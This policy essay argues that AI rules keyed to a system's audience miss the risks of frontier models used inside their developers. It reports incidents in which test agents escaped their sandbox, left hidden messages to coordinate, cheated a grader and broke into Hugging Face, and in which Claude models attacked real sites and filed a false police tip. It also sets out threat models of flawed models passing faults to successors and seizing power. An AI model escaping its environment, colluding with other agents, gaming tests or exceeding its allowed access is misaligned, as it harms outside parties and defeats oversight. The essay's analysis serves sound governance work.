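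| Google DeepMind's framework | Safety case review for large-scale use at advanced research levels | Safety case review at relevant levels | Regular capability evaluations |
| SB 53 | Published framework covering internal use | Transparency report | Summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Plan for internal-use risk | Published safety framework | Internal-use risk reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
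| SB 315 (from 2027) | Broadly similar to SB 53 | Broadly similar to SB 53 | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Plan for internal-use risk | Report to the AI Office | Updated reports, serious incident reports |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | No approval needed | Government approval | Government may block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government may block dangerous models | Liability for unintended actions |

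None of the laws in force requires a developer to get permission before its staff start using a model.

### What should developers disclose?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that reports on in-house models cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Usage is the category a report on a public product would be most likely to neglect. Two companies might have equally capable models, but one lets staff ask its model questions while the other lets its model change training code overnight with nobody watching. Both models would get the same score on a capability test, but a report on usage would show the difference, for instance by stating which systems the model can change and how much of its work a person reviews.

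Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single reporting standard to satisfy SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code. They want a developer to write a report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that the model is safe to deploy. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, allows the analysis to come after use has begun. To limit the work, Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that reports can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model.

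### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have some good reasons to keep details private. A public account of how a company monitors its models could help a disloyal employee avoid detection, and might end up in the training data of the models being monitored. News of a major advance could attract thieves or push competitors to hurry. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to protect trade secrets, privacy and public safety, and to comply with the law.

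These are mostly objections to publication, so they are weaker against confidential reports to a regulator. Maheshwari and colleagues would send most indicators of insider threats to regulators only. But an agency that held sensitive reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. Confidential reporting also prevents independent researchers from checking the developers' reasoning. As a compromise, Anthropic discloses that it has redacted something and, when an outside review takes place, has the reviewer assess whether the redactions were reasonable.

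Paperwork is probably a small part of the cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. At that rate, a company that spent $50 million running models in monitored training and tests would spend about $10 million more on monitoring. OpenAI also said that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delay. These expenses come from the safeguards themselves, and a company that took the risks seriously would face many of them even if no law required a report.

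Reporting too often can make the reports worse. Anthropic at first repeated its full assessments every three months, but found that this led teams to prioritize running tests frequently over improving them. In 2024 it allowed up to six months between assessments in some circumstances. A fixed schedule is also poorly suited to internal use, because a company can start using a much more capable model the day after it files a report.

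California and New York limit the burden of their laws by reserving the main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. Revenue is a convenient proxy for the ability to pay, but it comes largely from customers. A well-funded developer that kept its models entirely in-house might have almost no revenue, and so avoid the duties on internal use.

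## What harm can a model do before anyone outside its developer uses it?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion. The prototype had no public audience and was not used to decide anyone's benefits, job or visa, so neither its audience nor its effect on such decisions would have marked it as dangerous.

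### The Hugging Face break-in

The trouble became serious during a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to hack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many copies of the models took the test as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks with software tools. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, as OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

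Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, searched for the answers and left messages where other agents could find them. Soon they were dividing up the work. In these messages, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, but enough joined in to keep the attack going for days.

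| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gets unauthorised internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI's security team steps in |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
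| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own research network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, but OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

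None of this improved the agents' scores. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but some had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. The agents kept attacking another company for days to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include.

### Weaker safeguards inside than outside

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards because a hacking test is meant to measure the most a model can do, and a model that refuses to hack would score misleadingly low. But the test also lacked other protections that OpenAI's customers get by default. When the company later added ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software around it to the same kind of test, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

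The public product had strong protections and the internal test had weak ones, so in practice scrutiny was scaled by audience. This arrangement guarded against misuse by customers but left Hugging Face exposed to the model's own actions.

Monitoring had a similar gap, because the automated monitors that OpenAI already used elsewhere didn't cover this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved the monitors after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour.

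People also missed warning signs. One team at OpenAI saw an agent using the messages and the internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes a separate test in which another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gave itself administrator access. Material left behind by earlier agents' misbehaviour had made this easier.

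After the discovery, OpenAI stopped all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. The two-week training pause and the hold on its largest planned run followed. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work and began rewarding models in training for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible.

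OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The other reason was Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the warning came from a few days of internal tests, so the company learned of the danger while Astra had no customers.

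### Claude on real websites

In September 2026, Anthropic described four of its own incidents, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't. In the remaining case, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it realised that they were real. That may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts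 of the test.

In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, since Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. It took a harsher view in September, after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. In a simulated repeat of one case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were still willing to do so about 30% of the time. As at OpenAI, public products had better protection. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, would have blocked the three cases Anthropic studied closely.

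The October report was about milder behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- evading limits on the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages

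Some cases involved US federal, state or local government websites, and others arose in everyday work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. Nobody had asked the model to hack anything, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to exercises that reward breaking in.

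In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false homicide tip. On 18 July, it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

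*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company then waited at least nine more days to tell the police. It told them on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on 8 October according to Landymore. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

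Anthropic says the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but the police website's spam filter, not Anthropic, kept it from detectives. A more specific message might have passed the filter and cast suspicion on an innocent person. Haiku 4.5 was already public, so the case is evidence about internal testing, not about unreleased models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

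Other developers have had similar failures. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system during a test (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-known German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Bot Mutiny noted that Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it. If journalists had to uncover that incident, the public record is probably incomplete.

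### Toxic molecules on a drug company's computer

An internal model can be dangerous without acting on the outside world, because its output may be dangerous in the hands of its users. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) gives the standard example. The scientists worked with a small American company that used a model to look for new medicines while avoiding toxic molecules. For a conference on threats from new technology, they made the model seek toxic molecules instead, to see what would happen. Within hours it had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

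The model's audience was only a handful of scientists. Its output did not decide anyone's rights, so a rule based on the effects of a model's decisions would also have missed it. The experiment harmed nobody, because the scientists made none of the molecules. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and skill, and some of the predictions may have been wrong. But the experiment was cheap and quick, and the team said it had never seriously considered how someone could misuse its work.

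Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot requests for dangerous sequences. This screening is one of the barriers between a design and a weapon. In a more recent study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software no longer recognised them. The researchers worked on computers and didn't make the toxic proteins. They warned the people responsible for the screening software before publishing, and updates closed most, but not all, of the gap.

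### The case for research exemptions

Both studies also support leaving researchers alone. Urbina and his co-authors warned their field about a danger that many had overlooked, and Wittmann's team got a defence repaired. If each experiment had needed a regulator's approval, the scientists might have dropped the idea or spent months explaining it to officials who knew less about it.

Much research involves many small trials, most of which produce nothing useful. Suppose a doctoral student trains 200 small models in a year and discards nearly all of them. If a strict rule required one day of paperwork per model, the student would spend almost the whole working year filling in forms. A large company could hire someone to do this, but a university department often couldn't, so the rule might push research towards the companies with the most powerful models.

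Safety research especially needs freedom because it often requires models that behave badly. To test whether a monitor catches sabotage, for example, researchers need a model that attempts it. ExploitGym also had a safety purpose, since OpenAI used such tests to decide which safeguards a model would need before release. If a rule had required OpenAI to keep every public safeguard on during testing, the company would have learned less about what its models could do.

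An exemption from an AI law doesn't exempt anyone from other laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development and production of chemical weapons, whoever makes them, and countries enforce the ban through their own criminal law. Many also restrict particular chemicals and require laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to meet safety rules. Data protection law covers personal information, although it makes some allowances for research. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whether or not AI is used.

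These laws leave gaps for AI, though, because most cover substances or deliberate acts. A list of toxic molecules isn't a controlled chemical. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued for negligence, but only after the damage was done.

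Research exemptions are based on the assumption that an experiment's effects will stay in the laboratory. That is reasonable for a model that predicts the shape of proteins from sample data, but not for an agent that can write and run code. Under Canada's directive, the exemption ends when a system's results contribute to decisions about real clients. For agents, it might end when they can reach outside systems. But OpenAI believed that its agents couldn't, so an exemption that relied on the developer's own judgment would have covered the ExploitGym test until the break-in.

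### Why internal use can be riskier than release

Long before these incidents, two safety organisations argued that the rules focused too much on release, METR in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) and Apollo Research in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). METR compares testing before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the product, as soon as the model exists.

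Theft is the simplest example. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that a company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and the risks of internal use by telling staff to stop using it. Neither step prevents someone from stealing the weights. An unreleased model may be a more attractive target than a public one, since a thief can't pay to use it instead.

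Misuse by insiders is harder to judge. Employees may have access to a model without the refusals built into the public version, and METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. But there are far fewer employees than customers. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to do serious harm. That would be 1,000 people among 100 million customers, and an expected 0.03 among 3,000 employees. For insiders to cause the same expected harm, each dangerous insider would have to do about 33,000 times as much damage as a dangerous customer. That is far-fetched for fraud or fake nudes, but conceivable if only insiders could get the model's help with a biological weapon.

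Apollo Research was more concerned with models that help to build other models. If a model with a hidden fault writes the training code for its successor, it could pass the fault on, either by accident or because it is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The successor might then help to build the next one. A fault in a public chatbot has a good chance of showing up in users' screenshots within days, as the GPT-4o update's did, but one in training code might not be noticed until several models later, when much of the company's software depended on it.

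Developers already rely heavily on their models for this work. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026, drawing on the company's securities filing). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and increasingly directed and reviewed Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so other software, including AI, presumably does much of the checking.

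In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain such a large increase. Errors passed from model to model were mostly a concern about the future when METR and Apollo Research published their arguments in 2025, but they could now affect a substantial part of one leading developer's work.

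Both organisations also worry about power. A company that automated its own research could move far ahead of everyone else without governments or the public realising, and Apollo Research warned that this could undermine democratic institutions. METR adds that secrecy leaves people unprepared. For example, people can learn to distrust photographs if they know that a model can create perfectly realistic ones, but they are easier to fool if only the developer and a few others know. These harms wouldn't appear in an incident database, and there is no good way to quantify them.

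METR wants developers to keep testing models before release, and accepts that such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It also wants them to forecast what their next models will be able to do, test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and protect whistleblowers. It compares AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before anyone uses them.

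The comparison works well for theft but less well for testing. Biologists usually know that a pathogen is dangerous before they open the container, while AI developers often find out what a model can do by letting it try. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of dangerous abilities on an unreleased model, which is close to what METR had recommended. Testing early is still better than testing late, but developers need to contain the model on the assumption that it will be good at what the test measures.

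### Fewer users, closer supervision, little damage

Developers can reply that internal use is easier to control because they choose their staff, can train them, and can withdraw a model in minutes without disrupting customers. This is a strong argument when the concern is deliberate misuse. It is weaker when the concern is misbehaving agents, because even one researcher can start thousands of them.

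A developer can also keep complete records of internal use, whereas keeping all of its customers' conversations would raise serious privacy problems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident with Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August while collecting material for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Few government agencies could examine a benefits score that thoroughly.

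But a developer can keep good records without supervising its models closely. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents on its own servers, and disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's alert. In October 2026, METR reported that it and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. These companies have some of the world's leading AI experts, so a smaller developer would probably do no better.

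The best counterargument is that these incidents have done little damage so far. No published account of them describes a death or an injury. The recorded harm from simple programs used inside government agencies is far greater than from frontier models used inside the companies that built them. Hugging Face lost some private data and its staff spent time on repairs, but under Robodebt the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money they mostly didn't owe.

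The incidents also fall short of the worst predictions. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, evade oversight or pursue a goal beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's agents did work together without permission, but they started out trying to pass a test. Nobody has documented a model deliberately sabotaging its successor in real use.

But a short record of minor damage is weak evidence about the risk of severe harm, especially when the models keep changing. The agents that entered Hugging Face were looking for test answers. With the same access, agents with a more destructive goal could have deleted data that thousands of other developers rely on. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Luck also helped keep the outcomes mild, as with the spam filter in Philadelphia and the research model that happened to stop.

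### Delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, warns that postponing the release of a model that seems dangerous could backfire unless the developer also slows its internal use and development. The author calls the recommendation tentative and a personal view.

The argument starts from the claim that the most important moment comes before release. Suppose a developer lets a model with bad goals automate its research. The model builds a more capable successor that shares those goals and eventually becomes able to seize power. Testing the successor before its release is too late, because by then it may be able to escape, fool the test or persuade its developer to release it. Meanwhile, the delay before release has kept the public, outside researchers and most of government from seeing what the newest models can do.

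The gap between a company's internal and public models grows when releases are delayed longer or research speeds up. In an invented example, a company finishes a better model every three months and immediately starts using it internally. If it releases each model a month later, the public is never more than one model behind. If a review delays every release by nine months, the public is always three models behind. If the internal models then speed up research so that a new one is ready every six weeks, the same nine-month review leaves the public about six models behind.

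Claude Mythos is the post's main real example. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. The author would have released it soon after training, on the grounds that it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That standard seems too narrow, because such a model can still help criminals hack into hospitals. The delay also gave the organisations with early access time to repair their software.

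The post is more persuasive about rules in general. It lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and liability for harm as measures that have delayed public release or could. A developer may find it easier to comply by keeping a model in-house than by making it safe. This concern seems smaller for SB 53 than for a licence like the MONITOR Act's, because publishing a report takes less time than winning approval.

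The main objection is misuse by the public. The post's author thinks delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run, because defenders also need access to strong models to prepare. That may hold for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The author concedes that defence is probably harder in biology.

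Release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs. The author considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, because it could speed up AI development everywhere. Delaying release might also be worthwhile as a first step towards slowing internal use, if developers and governments then went on to slow it.

One compromise is to give selected outsiders early access. The post argues that this loses most of the benefits of a public release, since a small group can't discover everything a model can do or make society aware of it. This access also depends on the developer's goodwill. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute.

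For models that could automate most AI research, the post proposes that a company release a model publicly before using it for its own research, reversing the usual order. Outsiders would have a chance to find the model's faults before it helped build a successor. But if a model were too dangerous to release, the company would have to leave it unused, and competitors that didn't follow the same policy would gain an advantage.

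On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

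OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Customers couldn't misuse a model that stayed internal permanently, but thieves could still steal it and its faults could still spread to its successors. It would also have the smallest possible audience, so a rule based on audience would give it the least scrutiny even though its developers had decided it was too dangerous to release.

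## Which other tests could sort systems better?

A rule could sort systems by their effect on decisions, the number of people they affect, their capability, the access they have, or the time it takes to notice and undo an error. All five are closer to the causes of harm than audience is, but most take more work to measure.

### Decision effect

An assessor might need only an afternoon to estimate decision effect by reading how officials are supposed to use a system's output. An experiment takes longer but gives a better answer. Suppose a benefits agency hides its fraud score from officers in 200 randomly chosen cases and shows it in another 200. If the officers stop 10% of payments without the score and 30% with it, the score has a strong effect, regardless of what the agency's manual says about human judgment. For a tool that picks which cases officers open, the agency would have to compare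 the tool's picks with a random selection.

A rule that defines effects on decisions broadly can cover many trivial uses of AI. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill also covered small choices on the way to a final decision. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

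A narrow definition is easier to evade, since an agency can describe almost any tool as mere support, as DHS did with ELITE. A test based on decision effect also misses harm that involves no official decision, such as a companion chatbot's harmful influence on a teenager.

### The number of affected people

Counting affected people is easy for an organisation that keeps a file on each of them, but much harder for a search engine, because its rankings can ruin businesses that never appear in its records.

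The count should include everyone a system assesses. If a program ranks 50,000 patients and picks 1,500 for extra care, any patients it wrongly leaves out are among the other 48,500. A hospital group could make the program look 33 times smaller by reporting only the 1,500. An agency could also split a national system into 20 regional copies, each below the threshold, unless the rule counts copies with the same design together.

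The number of people a system affects doesn't measure how severely it affects them. A chatbot that helps a million visitors find web pages would rank above a tool that sends armed officers to 10,000 homes. A model under test might affect nobody until it gets out.

### Capability thresholds

A regulator can test what a model can do or use training compute as a proxy. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, is fairly easy to measure, and spares smaller developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute has let regulators roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that go into it. That worked best while most progress came from scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

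The link between compute and capability had weakened by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan say o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

Developers can also manipulate compute totals by choosing what to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate the training data. The total exceeds 10^26 only if generating the data counts. Failed training runs raise the same problem.

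Testing systems directly for dangerous abilities avoids these disputes, but it costs more and can give developers a reason not to look. If finding such an ability triggers heavy duties, a developer can stay in a lower tier by never testing for it. A rule could remove that advantage by treating an untested model as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise.

Capability thresholds miss simple software that does great harm, such as Robodebt. They can also miss risks that arise from combining systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that has a strong agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they pose a serious risk.

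### Actions and access

An administrator can list what a system is able to read, change, buy and send, often straight from its settings. This is probably the easiest of the five tests to run, and it can be done before anything has gone wrong.

But the settings can be wrong. OpenAI believed its agents had no internet access before they broke into Hugging Face. A reliable check therefore requires skilled staff to try to get out of the system's environment, and to try again when the environment changes.

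A developer could game the test by splitting permissions between agents that can message each other, so that one reads patient records and another sends email. It could also have an employee approve every action, but someone who approves 500 actions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

A test based on access misses systems that harm people only through what humans do with their output. For example, the Dutch benefits model couldn't stop a payment on its own, and a drug-discovery model can't synthesise a molecule.

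### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes already combine something like capability with something like access. Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* describes four risk groups that rank microbes by their danger to a healthy adult. The biosafety level, which determines the physical containment, also depends on the procedure. In the steps set out by New York's Wadsworth Center, staff choose an initial level based on the microbe's hazards, then examine the procedures before settling the final level.

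The fifth edition of the US manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* identifies the potential to release microbes into the air as the most important feature of a procedure. The same bacterium can therefore need more containment in an experiment that produces a fine spray than in one that keeps it in a sealed dish. Whether the laboratory intends to sell anything to the public makes no difference.

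An AI laboratory could work in the same order. A model that is good at hacking might need modest precautions while it only answers written questions, and strict isolation once it can run code.

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current manual, describes the hazards of many known agents. This gives biologists an advantage over AI developers, because every new frontier model is partly unfamiliar. The manual is only advisory, and it leaves much of the assessment to laboratories because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. AI developers with the same freedom would classify their own experiments.

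### Time to notice and undo an error

The damage from a fault grows with the time it goes on:

lasting harm = people harmed per day × days until someone fixes the fault × share of the harm that nobody can undo

Suppose a program harms ten people a day and its owner can fully compensate nine of them. That leaves one person a day with lasting harm, or four people if staff fix the fault in four days and 730 if they take two years.

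An organisation could measure its response with a drill, by planting 50 known errors in test cases and timing how long staff take to find them. Past records are less reliable, because an organisation that has never noticed an error has no delays to report. Organisations can also make delays look shorter by counting from when someone complains instead of when the error occurred. An appeals process that few people know how to use would also look good in the records.

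Catching an error quickly doesn't help when the harm is immediate and permanent. A nurse might notice a wrong dose within an hour, but by then it may have killed the patient. The test therefore has to cover both how long an error could last and whether anyone could undo the harm.

### How US banks check internal models

US bank regulators have long expected banks to check models that customers never see. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It covered quantitative methods for purposes such as approving loans, valuing assets and measuring risk. The regulators expected banks to take the most care where a model had a material impact on their decisions or where its failure could badly damage their finances. A model that three analysts used could therefore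 get more scrutiny than one on the bank's website.

The guidance relied on what it called "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people look for a model's faults and get them corrected. They need competence, the right incentives and enough influence to get changes made. The regulators warned that a model's own users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It sorts models by materiality, which combines a model's purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A bank may only need to keep track of immaterial models and watch for changes that would make them material. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe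 practices.

The new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents because both are changing quickly. Banks must work out their own controls for these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to request information on how banks use them. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules, so it wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's.

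Materiality to a bank also differs from harm to other people. A lending model that wrongly rejects thousands of poor applicants might barely affect the bank's profits. To use this approach for AI in general, regulators would have to consider the exposure of everyone the model affects instead of the bank's.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. The press called the trades the "London Whale" because the bank's London traders had taken such large positions. The episode involved an internal risk model with a very small audience, as described in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

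The model estimated value at risk, roughly the most a portfolio would lose in a day with 95% confidence. In January 2012 the traders' positions pushed both their office and the whole bank over their limits. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bankwide limit. On 30 January the bank approved a new model for the office, which cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. That put the office back under its normal limit of $95 million without it selling anything. By the end of March, the portfolio had tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion.

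The new value-at-risk model was seriously flawed. Its designer worked with the traders, had never built such a model and felt pressured to finish quickly. He entered data into spreadsheets by hand, and errors went unnoticed for months. One error probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices moved.

SR 11-7 was nine months old by then, and JPMorgan had an internal model review group. The reviewers found problems and requested plans to fix them, but approved the model before anyone had carried out the plans, and nobody ever did. The traders had a strong incentive to accept a lower figure, and their wish to end the breach put pressure on the reviewers to decide quickly. The OCC later said that the reviewers should have held firm.

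The OCC had received emails about the new model but asked no questions. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, OCC officials later told a Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The regulator was using its own proxy for risk, which led it to focus on the wrong office.

Better software might not have prevented the loss. In late February another measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the actual loss, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". Still, the new model let the traders buy more without breaking their limit.

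The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate any model that substantially lowers measured risk. An AI rule could require an independent check whenever an organisation moves a system to a lower tier. Such a rule would have required a check in July 2026, when DHS downgraded its identity tool for travellers without explanation.

### Regulating the company

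Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of particular models or uses. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They argue that a rule for the whole company would need fewer updates, because companies change more slowly than their models, and that regulators wouldn't have to define when an altered model becomes a new one. Such a rule could also address dangers that don't come from a model's features, such as a spy stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging safety systems. Banks and insurers already face rules of this kind because their products change quickly and depend on how the whole firm is run.

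A spending threshold is fairly easy to check from a company's accounts. Unlike the revenue thresholds in California and New York, it would also cover a rich developer that kept its models in-house. A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, the split would be easy to spot.

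The main objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for those companies. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear among them first.

Their proposal deliberately leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. It would not cover a benefits agency's risk score, so it could only be one part of a wider scheme.

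Lawfare reports that US officials are considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation. Under a government agency's supervision, the organisation would set binding rules for every frontier developer. Critics expect that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development.

### Six systems compared

The table applies audience and the five alternatives to six systems. "Yes" means that the test would send the system for close scrutiny, on these assumptions:

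- **Audience:** the public can use the system.
- **Decision effect:** its output decides or narrows down who gets a benefit, a job or a visit from the police.
- **Affected people:** it affects at least 10,000 people a year.
- **Capability:** it could help someone cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack.
- **Access:** it could change something outside its own environment without a person's approval.
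- **Slow or permanent:** a serious error could last over a month or be impossible to undo.

| System | Audience | Decision effect | Affected people | Capability | Access | Slow or permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Web-navigation chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Benefits risk model | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
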